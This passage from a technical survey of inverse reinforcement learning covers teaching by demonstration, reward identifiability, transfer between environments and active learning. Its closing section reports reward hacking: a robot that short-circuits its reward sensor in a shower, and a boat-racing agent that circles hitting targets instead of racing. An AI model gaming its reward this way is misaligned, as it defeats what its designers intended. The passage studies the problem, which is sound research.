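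They tested the rule in the grid navigation task from the earlier sections, in which the agent watches one path and then starts from a random cell. They used two versions of the task, with 3 and 10 features, and drew 500 random sets of reward weights for each. For every set, they gave the agent both an expert and an instructive demonstration. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best cell and stays there, while the instructive path visits both areas of high reward.

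The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, more accurate estimates of the reward in each cell, and better predictions of the paths a person with the true reward would take. All three differences were far larger than chance would produce. On the last two measures, the advantage was greater with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because one path gives little information about ten weights. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the agent learned, and the researchers had tuned η beforehand, so real people would probably teach less well.

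A follow-up experiment varied how rational the agent assumed the person to be. Regret was lowest when the agent assumed an intermediate level of rationality. As with β earlier, an agent that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards that have the same best path.

People do change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, model a teacher who chooses paths by what an observer would conclude from them:

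P(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α

P_observer is the posterior of someone who expects no teaching, and a larger α means a more careful teacher. The same idea explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, even though random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either list.

In the main experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were either safe or carried a two-point penalty, depending on the round. Some people only had to do the task. Others knew that an observer would watch their path and then use what it showed on a different grid. The second group often went back and forth between several safe colours, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. Looping between orange and purple without ever stepping on cyan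 suggests that orange and purple are safe and cyan is not. An ordinary IRL algorithm that made no allowance for teaching learned the rewards more accurately from the second group's paths than from the first group's.

Safe tiles carried no penalty, however, so people could take detours without losing reward. The experiment is good evidence that people will teach when they lose little or no reward by doing so, but it doesn't show how much reward they would give up to teach.

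### Computing the best pair of policies

If the person chooses actions for their effect on the agent, and the agent interprets them accordingly, the two policies depend on each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by using the single-player version of the game from the first section, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The single player is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator updates its beliefs about θ from the resulting action.

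The difficulty is that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. If the person has |Aᴴ| actions and there are |Θ| possible rewards, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator has to combine each with every action of the agent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which only the person knows the recipe, and each player can add one ingredient or do nothing at each step. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so the coordinator has 3³ × 3 = 81 choices per step if there are three possible recipes, and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 if there are six.

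Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules. Planning works backwards from the end of the game, so when the algorithm reaches a given step, it already has candidate plans for how the agent will respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ, so for each plan the algorithm can calculate what every action would be worth to them:

Q(s, aᴴ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(s′; θ, plan after aᴴ)

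It keeps the best action for each θ and discards the other rules. This leaves only the agent's three actions to choose from at each step, and the resulting policies are still optimal.

With three recipes, the new method cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients increases the computing time more than adding recipes does. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the old one failed to finish in two hours. Approximate versions solved a game with about 10¹⁰ states, and AssistanceZero, which a later section covers, uses neural networks to handle far larger ones. The update also works for people who make mistakes, because the algorithm doesn't have to assume that the person takes the best action. It can use any rule that turns Q-values into probabilities, such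 as the Boltzmann formula.

The solutions include actions that would make no sense if the person were working alone. Suppose the person wants either soup, which needs tomatoes, or a sandwich, which doesn't. If they want soup, they add tomatoes. If they want a sandwich, they wait for a turn, even though adding bread would be useful, because bread goes into both recipes and adding it would signal their choice less clearly.

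*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measured the benefit in a similar kitchen with four recipes. When the simulated person took the agent's learning into account and the agent expected this, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time with β = 5. The rate was only 46% when the person acted as an ordinary expert and the agent used standard IRL. With β = 1, the rates were 29% and 24%, because the person's actions were too noisy to convey much either way.

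These figures assume that both players follow the same solution, but a game can have several. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to ask for the red object would be mathematically just as good if both players expected it, but people tend to match the colours.

### When the agent misreads the person

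An agent may not know whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their own reward and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to inform a learner. A literal agent assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic agent assumes the person is teaching a literal agent.

In one example, an agent watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable. The pavement is always acceptable, and if the grass is too, both routes are equally good. Someone who doesn't mind the grass takes each route half the time if they are acting literally, but always walks on the grass if they are teaching, to show that it is acceptable. Anyone who does mind stays on the pavement.

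Suppose the agent starts at even odds that the grass is off limits and sees the person take the pavement. A literal agent concludes that the grass is off limits with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3. A pedagogic agent becomes certain that it is, because a teacher who didn't mind the grass would have used it. Expecting teaching therefore makes the avoided state much more informative. If the person is teaching, the literal agent's conclusion is weaker than it should be. But if the person is literal and doesn't mind the grass, there is a 50% chance that the pedagogic agent will become wrongly certain that the grass is off limits.

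Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of misreading can never be the less costly one. Write U(person, agent) for the reward both players share, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic agent is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal agent as a literal person does, or they would have no reason to teach. The third holds because the literal agent is the best partner for a literal person. So treating a teacher as literal (the second term) gives a result at least as good as treating a literal person as a teacher (the last).

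Malik and colleagues' simulations of the cooking game, with four recipes, show the same asymmetry. Both agents in this table assume that the person makes no mistakes:

| Simulated person | Right recipe, agent expects teaching | Right recipe, agent expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
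| Doesn't teach, Boltzmann-rational | 36% | 38% |

When a person acts to teach, their behaviour matters far more than the agent's expectations. An agent that does not expect to be taught still benefits fully from a good teacher.

Milli and Dragan then tested both agents on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. Each agent had to identify the true reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic agent did significantly worse with literal people than the literal agent did with people who were teaching. With the teachers, the literal agent also did slightly better than the pedagogic agent, which should have had the advantage, but this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model assumed, the pedagogic agent did better.

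Part of the reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach taught the way the model describes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal agent's hardly changed. The pedagogic agent was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

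A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour helped the pedagogic agent predict people's actions much better but didn't improve its guesses about their rewards. Milli and Dragan use a small constructed dataset to prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring rewards. In their example, the agent considers two rewards equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model of behaviour compensates for this wrong prior. With the right prior, the more accurate model would infer rewards better in that dataset, so the example shows the risk of combining parts that are each slightly wrong and isn't a reason to prefer bad models.

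A pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more favourable to agents that expect teaching. Twelve people cooked with both kinds of agent and knew which one expected to be taught. That agent was clearly more successful with five possible recipes, but not with two to four. Ten of the twelve people preferred it. This is weak evidence because so few people took part, and in practice a person might not know what the agent expects.

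### Teaching with a single action

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue in their July 2026 paper that an agent should expect teaching because this gives the person more control. In their example, two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the person and the agent will each add one more. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. (The names are added here for convenience.)

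Suppose the agent gives the squat shape a prior probability b, and the person puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the squat shape always does this, and a literal person who wants the tall shape does it half the time. A literal agent's belief in the squat shape rises to 2b / (1 + b), by the same calculation as for the pavement. If b is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the agent puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the agent infers that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side. If b is below 1/3, the person gets the tall shape wherever they put their block, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

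Their method for removing this limit takes one round of reasoning:

1. Work out what a literal person would do for each goal.
2. Work out how a literal agent would respond to each action, including some random mistakes.
3. Work out what a person who anticipates those responses would do. Someone who wants the tall shape now starts on top, because a block at the side might lead the agent to add another there. Someone who wants the squat shape starts at the side.
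4. Interpret the real person's action as coming from the person in step 3.

A block at the side now means "squat" and a block on top means "tall", whatever the prior was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for perfectly rational players, this gives an optimal pair of policies for the rest of the game if every goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclips game doesn't meet these conditions, because teaching reduces the reward there and three actions can't identify every value of θ. How to extend the method to actions that only narrow down the goal is an open question.

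The block example also shows what the agent risks by expecting a teacher. If 20% of people want the squat shape and the agent knows this, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal agent | Pedagogic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The literal agent always builds the tall shape, which is right for 80% of people. The pedagogic agent fails whenever a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side, which is 40% of the time. This matches Milli and Dragan's ranking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pedagogic agent responds more to what the person does, however accurate the model is. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic agent can start differently next time, whereas no first move gets the squat shape from the literal agent. This argument is a good one when the agent is an assistant whose user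 can see the results and adapt, but it doesn't apply when the agent learns from recordings of people who never knew it would be watching.

The method also depends on the random mistakes in step 2. If the imagined literal agent made none, both first moves would lead to the tall shape when b is 0.2, so a person would have no reason to prefer either, and their choice would reveal nothing about what they want. When the agent's β is 1, a person with β of about 7 who wants the tall shape starts on top 95% of the time. When the agent's β is 10, the person would need a β above 1,000 to be as consistent, because the two moves differ in value by only about 0.0025. The designer can choose the lower β for the imagined agent, but can't make real people imagine an agent that makes as many mistakes.

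### Learning what the signals mean

In the other July 2026 paper, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study whether two players can develop a set of signals by playing repeatedly. The person's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the person acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The measure of success is *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the players earned and a chosen share of what the best fixed pair of policies, picked in hindsight, would have earned.

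Even a small game, with five preferences and four actions on each side, has 4⁵ × 4⁴ = 262,144 policy pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the agent's policy as a list with one response for each of the person's actions. Whatever their preference, the person can pick the entry that serves them best, so adding a good entry helps less when the list already contains others. Known algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns to earn about 63% of the best possible reward, the share mentioned in the first section.

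The players still have to coordinate. The person's algorithm plans for both players, follows its own half of the plan and rarely changes the plan. The agent runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each action it might see the person take, so it can keep up with the changes. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from the 63% share grows at most roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, it grows at most roughly as the square root of T. By these bounds, making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it.

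The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the loss in some games would grow in proportion to T under any algorithm. The person also has to follow a specially designed algorithm, which nobody would do naturally. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case closest to the original CIRL game, a long interaction in which the person's preferences stay the same.

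Their agent learns from its own rewards which response to each signal works best, and never has to infer the person's reward function. This makes the agent easy to build, but it loses the advantage of indirect evidence, since it has to try a response before it can learn how good the result is.

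## Checking which rewards the behaviour can determine

Suppose the agent has watched the person in the hallway for years and has exactly the right human model, with β = 2. The person goes left on 88% of mornings, so the kitchen must be worth 1 more than the workshop. The kitchen and workshop could be worth 1 and 0, or −1 and −2. The person would behave identically in both cases, but the difference matters once the agent can also take them to the garage, which it knows is worth 0. The kitchen is the best of the three places in the first case, but the garage is the best in the second.

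Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited behavioural data would single out one reward function. Several reward functions may still fit the data even when the agent has resolved the ambiguity between what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, as it has here. Some of this remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions over states agree on the best behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. They assume that tasks go on forever. If the person could end a task early, a constant would matter because it would make staying longer better or worse. Adding 2 to the rewards for the kitchen, the workshop and the garage would therefore leave the best behaviour unchanged. The ambiguity in the hallway example matters because the garage's reward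 stays at 0 while the rewards for the other two rooms change.

Watching the person on more mornings in the same hallway can't help determine what the kitchen is worth to them, but watching them make a different choice could. Forced to choose between the kitchen and the garage, they would pick the kitchen 88% of the time if it was worth 1 and 12% if it was worth −1.

### Potential shaping

Rewards can also differ in a less obvious way without affecting behaviour. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step to:

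R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*. The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step. Discounting makes that later loss worth γΦ(s′), so it cancels the gain. Over a whole path starting in s, only −Φ(s) remains. Every Q(s, a) therefore falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in s, so the person's choices don't change. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1). The earlier example, with a bonus of 900 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, was also potential shaping, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 on the kitchen.

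Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result that, under the maximum causal entropy model, one can choose the value of every state arbitrarily and still find a reward function that explains the observed policy. Even unlimited data from one environment therefore leave one free number per state. GenPQR, the regression method described earlier, avoids this problem by requiring a reference action whose reward the designer already knows in each state.

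If rewards depend only on the state, the agent has less to work out, and one environment can be enough provided the person's actions give them enough control over where they go. One can check this by subtracting the transition table of each action from that of a reference action and stacking the results. The rank of the stack, which is the number of independent rows, has to be one less than the number of states. With three states (the hallway, kitchen and workshop), the rank would have to be 2. But the two doors lead to different places only from the hallway, so there is one non-zero row and the rank is 1. From that row, the agent can learn only the difference between the kitchen and the workshop.

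### When an action starts leading somewhere else

Ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter if the agent acts in the same environment where it watched the person. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational person's policy rank the policies in that environment in the same order. For an optimal person, the compatible rewards all have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently.

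Problems arise with transfer, which means using a reward learned in one environment to choose actions in another where actions have different effects. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 0 and the workshop 1, with γ = 0.9 and no other rewards. The agent learns a reward function that fits the person's behaviour perfectly but includes a potential of 10 on the kitchen. The learned function therefore adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going left and subtracts 10 in the kitchen. Then builders move the left door so it opens into the garage, which is worth 0.

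| Action | True value | Value under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, to the workshop | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Left, to the kitchen | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (0 − 10) = 0 |
| Left, to the garage | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

Before the change, the learned reward gives both doors their true values. Afterwards, the agent still counts the 9 for going left but never reaches the kitchen, where a penalty would have cancelled it. The agent takes the person to the garage every morning, and they lose 0.9 each time.

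The agent made this mistake because it attached the bonus to the action. If it had attached the bonus to arriving in the kitchen, the bonus would have disappeared along with the door. Potential shaping of that kind is harmless under any transition function. But rewards for arriving somewhere are ambiguous in another way, because when an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour depends only on their average reward, so the agent can't infer the reward for each one.

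Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go directly right, diagonally up to the right or diagonally down to the right. Steps in the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function might give 3 for moving directly right, −3 for moving directly left and 0 for everything else. Another might give −3 for directly right, 3 for directly left, 3 for either diagonal to the right and −3 for either diagonal to the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry grid, where every step goes in the intended direction, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

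Their general result is that behaviour in one environment can't guarantee that the inferred reward will transfer to another. If the transition function differs in even one state, some of the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour disagree about the new environment as much as any two reward functions can, whatever that behaviour was. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

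This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones with huge potentials. Suppose the left door leads to the garage only with probability p and otherwise still leads to the kitchen. Under the learned reward, going left is worth 9p, so the agent makes the wrong choice only if p is above 0.1. With a potential of 1,000 on the kitchen, it would make the wrong choice if p was above 0.001. A small change in the environment does serious damage only if the learned reward contains large amounts that happened to cancel before the change.

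### Watching the person in two environments

The agent could rule out the false bonus of 9 by watching the person after the builders had left. A person who received 9 for going left would then go left, but the real person still prefers the workshop. Rolland and colleagues work out when observing a second environment is enough to rule out every error of this kind.

They consider two people with the same reward function acting in different environments, or one person whose environment changes. In each environment, the agent can explain the behaviour using any set of state values, which it can write as v¹ for one environment and v² for the other. But both explanations must give the same reward for every state and action. This requirement produces |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One unknown always remains free, because adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing. The agent can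 recover the reward up to that constant exactly when the equations determine everything else:

rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1

Here Tⁱₐ is the transition table for action a in environment i, and γᵢ is that environment's discount factor. A designer who knows the transition functions can check this condition before collecting any data. It held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tested. It also held for two 100-cell grids that differed only in how often the person slipped (40% and 20% of the time) and for a single grid with two people who differed only in their discount factors.

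However many environments the agent observes a person in, it cannot determine their reward for a part of the state that changes independently of their actions, such as the weather. If the person loves sunshine, that reward raises the value of every action equally, so it never shows in their behaviour. The agent can safely ignore this preference until one of its own choices affects how much sunshine the person gets, such as the choice of a holiday destination.

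An agent often doesn't need to know the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which holds when watching someone in a third environment would reveal nothing new after the first two. Any reward compatible with the behaviour in the first two environments then leads to optimal behaviour in the third. In a grid where wind pushed people, the agent never recovered the true reward, because people couldn't control the wind. But after watching four people under different wind patterns, it could plan optimally for any other pattern.

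Rolland and colleagues found something similar in a standard model of how a firm invests, in which productivity varies randomly. The firm's behaviour in two environments left much of the reward undetermined but was enough to predict what the firm would do when productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and the cost of investment, the agent recovered the reward exactly.

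### How different the environments need to be

The rank condition applies to an agent that knows the person's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition isn't enough for an agent that sees only a finite number of demonstrations.

In their example, there are two rooms, worth 0 and 1, and two actions. In one environment, the person ends up in the worthless room 75% of the time whatever they do, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which room they prefer. In the other, they end up there 25% of the time, except that one action taken in the worthless room makes staying there slightly more likely. The rank condition holds however small this effect is. But if the effect is one percentage point, the person avoids that action about 50.2% of the time, and someone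 with the opposite preferences avoids it about 49.8% of the time. The agent would need more than 100,000 observed choices to tell the two people apart reliably. If it guesses wrong and then acts in an environment where actions matter, it will steer the person away from the room they like.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour, and these changes form a flat surface (a subspace) in the space of all reward functions. Two environments determine the reward if their surfaces share only the constant shift. If the surfaces nearly coincide in some other direction, the agent can determine the reward in principle but needs very precise data. The *principal angles* between the surfaces measure this. The smallest is always zero, because of the constant shift, so the second smallest,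 θ₂, is the one that matters. If the observed behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the agent loses at most:

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ depend on the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They also prove a result for an agent that has watched only one environment. Its loss in a new environment is at most

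(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)}

where θ_max is the largest angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the largest distance between any two reward functions that the designer allows. When the environment changes only a little, θ_max is small and so is the loss from the change. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because D rules out enormous potentials. In the hallway, a limit on D corresponds to knowing that the potential on the kitchen is 10 rather than 1,000.

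The bounds are too loose to use as numerical guarantees. In the usual maximum causal entropy model with γ = 0.9, if the largest reward equals the weight the person puts on variety, one factor in the two-environment bound is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. But the pattern the bounds predict did appear in simulations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an agent between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each of two grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. Stronger winds made the grids differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in a grid with a south wind and in a windless one with rearranged controls.

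### Choosing what to observe next

If the agent can choose the situations in which it watches the person, it can look for ones that distinguish between the remaining hypotheses about the person's reward. Amin and colleagues show how quickly this could work in an ideal case. In their repeated IRL problem, the person's reward function θ stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For example, θ might include courtesy to other drivers, while the task adds a reward for parking the car.

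Suppose every reward in θ lies between −1 and 1, and the agent sets tasks in which the person can either stay where they are or move to a reference state worth 0. If the kitchen is worth −0.3, the search goes like this:

1. With no added reward, the person leaves the kitchen, so it is worth at most 0.
2. With 0.5 added for staying, they stay, so it is worth at least −0.5.
3. With 0.25 added, they leave, so it is worth at most −0.25.

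Each task halves the range, and eight tasks narrow it to less than 0.01. The agent can search for every state's reward at the same time, so a larger environment doesn't require more tasks. But the method works only if the person never makes a mistake and the agent can set any task and offer rewards on the same scale as the person's own.

Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every θ not yet ruled out, and acts on the θ at the centre. Each correction rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however many tasks there are and whoever chooses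 them. The agent might never learn θ. If it gets the same task every day, it can repeat the person's demonstration, and only an unfamiliar task can lead to both a mistake and new information.

Real choices of environment usually fall between these extremes. A robotics lab can easily change the friction or the weight of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues study an agent that has a fixed list of environments and requests demonstrations in whichever ones it chooses. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method has two phases:

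1. Go through the environments in turn, requesting demonstrations in each, until the estimated weights are roughly right.
2. For each environment, calculate how much the person's behaviour there would depend on the combinations of weights that are still uncertain.
3. Request the next demonstrations in the environment where this dependence is greatest, update the weights and go back to step 2.

After the first phase, the agent's largest loss in any of the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. An agent that kept requesting demonstrations from each environment in turn would waste most of its requests if only one environment in a hundred was informative. In environments outside the list, the agent may also have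 a loss that more demonstrations can't remove, if the best action there depends on something none of the listed environments reveals.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. When they skipped the first phase and chose actively from the start, 20 demonstrations did as well as 100 did with taking turns. The full method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with this version, which suggests that its first phase was too long. They had set that phase to a third of all demonstrations because the length that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward.

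In another test, the agent learned from 100 demonstrations in ten random environments, some similar and some very different, and then acted in 1,000 new ones:

| How the agent learned | Largest loss in the new environments |
|---|---|
| Chose actively from the start | 0.126 |
| Took turns first, then chose actively | 0.136 |
| Used an earlier method for designing environments | 0.165 |
| Took turns throughout | 0.196 |
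| Copied behaviour seen in one environment | 0.200 |
| Used IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

The last two rows count against the usual argument for IRL, which is that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. When the agent had seen only one environment, the reward it learned transferred worse than a copy of the behaviour. When all ten environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

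These demonstrations all came from simulated people who followed the maximum causal entropy model, and the agent was given their exact noise level. The active method relies heavily on this noise. It often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. A noisy person with nothing to aim for wanders evenly in every direction, which shows that all the cells they can reach have the same reward. A real person who saw that the goals were out of reach might stand still, and the agent would infer that they preferred that cell.

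### Planning with every reward that fits

When the agent can't collect more data, it can keep all the rewards compatible with its evidence instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a restriction on the reward. A demonstration might restrict it to functions that make the person's policy optimal, and a comparison might restrict it to functions that rank one path above another. The rewards that satisfy all the restrictions form the *feasible set*.

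Suppose the agent knows from the hallway that the kitchen is worth 1 more than the workshop, and that no room is worth less than −2 or more than 2. The kitchen could then be worth anything from −1 to 2. If the agent has to choose between the kitchen and the garage, which is worth 0, its decision depends on how it uses this range:

- Most existing methods pick some reward function that fits and act as if it were true. If the agent happens to pick (−1, −2), it chooses the garage and could lose as much as 2.
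- Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the largest possible loss. The agent should choose the kitchen with probability 2/3, which limits the expected loss to 2/3 whether the kitchen is worth −1 or 2.
- The agent could instead minimise its average loss over the feasible set. If it gives every possible value equal weight, the kitchen is worth 0.5 on average, so it always chooses the kitchen and risks losing 1.

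Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for a particular use. It is 2/3 for choosing between the kitchen and the garage, and zero for choosing between the kitchen and the workshop, since the kitchen is better under every reward in the set. The agent can therefore check whether its evidence is good enough for the decision it faces, even if it is far from knowing the reward. However, finding the worst-case choice can take a lot of computation, and their efficient algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

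Averages are easier to compute. The expected reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of individual states and actions, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive a formula for this average and show how to estimate it from demonstrations.

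Lazzati and Metelli also argue that giving equal weight to all rewards favours some policies over others. For example, a hallway might have one door to the kitchen, one to the workshop and a third that leads to either room with equal probability. If only the rooms carry rewards, the third door can never be the single best choice, so an agent that starts with equal weights assumes from the outset that nobody prefers it. They instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance. That is a reasonable default if the designer knows nothing about the person, but a designer usually knows that people's behaviour serves some recognisable purpose, and most of the possible policies in a large environment would not.

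Feasible sets can also take the place of a detailed human model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour from several imperfect people, each with a declared limit on how much reward they lose through mistakes. Suppose someone goes left on 88% of mornings and loses at most 0.1 a morning on average. If the workshop is better by δ, they lose 0.88δ, so δ is at most 0.11. If the kitchen is better by δ, they lose 0.12δ, so δ is at most 0.83. The agent can find these limits without assuming that the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Even someone who always goes right provides information, because if they lose at most 0.5 a morning, the kitchen can't be better by more than 0.5.

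Each additional person either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can eventually all have the same best policy even if nobody in the data behaves nearly optimally, as long as people's mistakes cover enough different situations and the declared limits are almost exact. They also construct cases in which the feasible set converges to the right answer while methods based on maximum entropy or on ranking the demonstrators remain substantially wrong.

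The method can exclude the true reward if a declared limit is too strict. It also always keeps a reward function that makes everything equally good in the set, because nobody could lose anything under it. Kim and colleagues have to add further conditions to avoid choosing such a reward.

### Predicting choices when the reward is known

Even an observer who can see the rewards may be unable to predict what someone will do in new circumstances, because the choice also depends on their beliefs about cause and effect. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for an observer watching an AI system. They assume that the system knows exactly how its decisions turn out in the environment where it was observed, and that it picks the decision it expects to work best.

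In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two patients in five have a certain blood pressure. All of them do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for people who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. The data don't settle this, because nobody has seen how the other three patients in five would respond with their blood pressure changed. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit all the data. Under one, treatment 1 would help 80% of patients and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%.

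Patients who naturally have this blood pressure contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's lead among all patients. The remaining 60% could all favour either treatment, so treatment 1's lead after the change lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. They prove that when the decision-maker has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment if and only if another treatment's known lead is larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. If 90% of patients already had this blood pressure and treatment 1 helped half of them more than treatment 0 did, its lead would be at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the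 observer could rule out treatment 0.

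## Using several viewpoints to detect corrupted evidence

The inferences in the earlier sections all depend on the agent observing its evidence correctly. Everitt and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the highest possible reward. In another, a CIRL agent misreads what the person does in one state and concludes that they like being there much more than they do. A third, real example comes from 2016, when Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have.

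### Errors that stay in one place

To describe such cases, Everitt and colleagues add one ingredient to the ordinary Markov decision process. In a *corrupt-reward* Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function C_s, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is, which makes the shower a corrupt state. The agent sees only R̂, the output of C_s, but its regret depends on the true reward Ṙ.

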